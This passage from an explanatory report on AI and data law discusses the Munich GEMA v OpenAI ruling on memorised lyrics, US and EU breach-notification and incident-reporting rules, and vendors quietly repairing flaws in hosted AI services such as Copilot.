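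Stout reaches a similar conclusion from American law, where liability generally arises from disclosure, use or access, not from statistical patterns in weights. Stout also warns against treating invented statements as leaks. If a model's guess that John Doe is a lawyer in Chicago counted as a breach, the law would require notices about records that never existed.

The French regulator has joined PANAME, a project with the country's cybersecurity agency and two other public bodies to test whether models process personal data, according to Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches*.

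### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

The best-known European judgment on what a model contains is about copyright. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over nine German songs, and the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in its favour on 11 November 2025. RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reports that the court found that both memorising the lyrics in the models and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers infringed copyright. The court therefore treated the lyrics as present in the weights, even though nobody can read them by opening the file.

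The court accepted that removing training data from a finished model is difficult but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringements. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests this could mean output filters, licences or retraining. The court rejected part of GEMA's case, finding that the chatbot's altered versions of the lyrics did not seriously infringe anyone's personality rights, according to MME (2026), a Swiss law firm.

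TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* finds parts of the German court's reasoning helpful and others unconvincing. It also notes that the ruling came just after the English High Court decided, in Getty Images' case, that an image model which does not store copies of the photographs is not itself an infringing copy. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the judges worked from different findings about what the models had retained.

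OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and Hogan Lovells' case tracker, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that the lower court had also pointed to a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's top court was due to clarify how to interpret the relevant copyright rules.

The ruling weakens the argument that weights are only statistics and so can't contain anything. It doesn't settle the privacy question, because the test in copyright law is whether a model contains a copy of a work, while the test under the GDPR is whether information relates to an identifiable person. GEMA also knew which texts to ask the chatbot for, an advantage most individuals lack.

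### American duties and the EU AI Act

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR's breach rules. All 50 states have their own laws, which typically apply when an outsider acquires a name together with an item the law lists, such as a Social Security number or a bank account number with its password. Many states list medical information too. A pasted list of names and home addresses would be a breach in the Netherlands but often wouldn't require a notice in an American state. Many states don't require a company to notify people if it concludes that harm is unlikely.

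For health data, a federal rule under HIPAA binds hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors. An unpermitted disclosure counts as a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the data was compromised, and the organisation must inform the patient, among others, of a breach. The rule treats a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known of it with reasonable diligence, so a hospital can't gain time on a quiet leak by failing to look for it. But the missed deadline will go unnoticed unless someone eventually finds the leak.

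Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, listed companies must also report material cybersecurity incidents to investors in a public filing. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A victim might learn about an incident from news coverage of the filing, but a leak of one patient's record is very unlikely to be material to a large company.

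| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who gets the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 33 | The controller becomes aware of a breach | 72 hours, where feasible | The regulator |
| GDPR, Article 34 | The controller becomes aware of a high-risk breach | Without undue delay | The people affected |
| US state laws | Usually the company's discovery of the breach | Varies; 30 days in California since January 2026 | The people affected, and often state officials |
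| HIPAA | Discovery, or the day reasonable diligence would have led to it | 60 days at most | Patients and the federal health department; also the media for large breaches |
| SEC rule | The company decides that the incident is material | Four business days | Investors |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days at most, and less for the gravest cases | A national authority |

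The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. These reports go to an authority, not to the people affected. A serious incident can include a violation of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a large privacy leak might qualify, but an ordinary office assistant is usually not a high-risk system.

The Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest, as part of a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an effort to cut compliance costs. Companies should therefore not rely on the 2024 timetable. Separately, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay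 since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine them for failing to report since 2 August 2026.

### Flaws that vendors repair without telling customers

A vulnerability alone doesn't trigger any of the data breach notices, so customers depend on the software industry's customs to learn about one. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports the flaw privately, the vendor fixes it, and then one or both publish. Researchers often set a 90-day deadline so that the vendor can't delay indefinitely. A flaw may also get a CVE identifier.

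This system developed around software that customers install. A company reads the notice, checks which version it has and updates the software. With a hosted AI service, the vendor changes its own servers and customers have nothing to update. In June 2024, Microsoft's security team wrote on its blog that cloud providers had traditionally seen no need to tell customers about a flaw if customers didn't have to act. Microsoft said it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install.

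EchoLeak got a CVE, but the gap Korman found in Copilot's audit log did not, because Microsoft rated it one level below critical. According to Radware, OpenAI also fixed ShadowLeak quietly.

Vendors have reasonable arguments for staying silent about a flaw. A detailed description could help attackers exploit the same flaw in another company's product, or in the vendor's own before the repair has reached every server. Large providers fix many flaws, and customers who got a message about each would probably stop reading them. If the vendor has searched good logs and found no misuse, a notice might alarm people needlessly.

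The first argument justifies delaying the notice, but it is weak once the repair is complete, particularly if the notice gives only the affected feature and the dates. A searchable public list would answer the second argument, because nobody would have to read it all. The third depends on the quality of the vendor's logs, which customers can't check.

As with the gap in Copilot's log, customers may need to investigate past activity even when they have nothing to install, so they have to hear of a flaw before the evidence disappears. Microsoft repaired the first of the three ReLeak flaws on 17 September 2026, and Cato published its findings 77 days later. By then, a customer that deletes its prompts after 30 days would have had none left to check from before the repair.

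The law only partly fills this gap. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software products to report flaws they know attackers are exploiting, but it mostly doesn't cover stand-alone online services. A large customer could demand more in its contract, such as the start and end dates of every repaired flaw that could have exposed its data or left its logs incomplete. A small architecture firm probably couldn't get such a clause and would have to follow the researchers' blogs.
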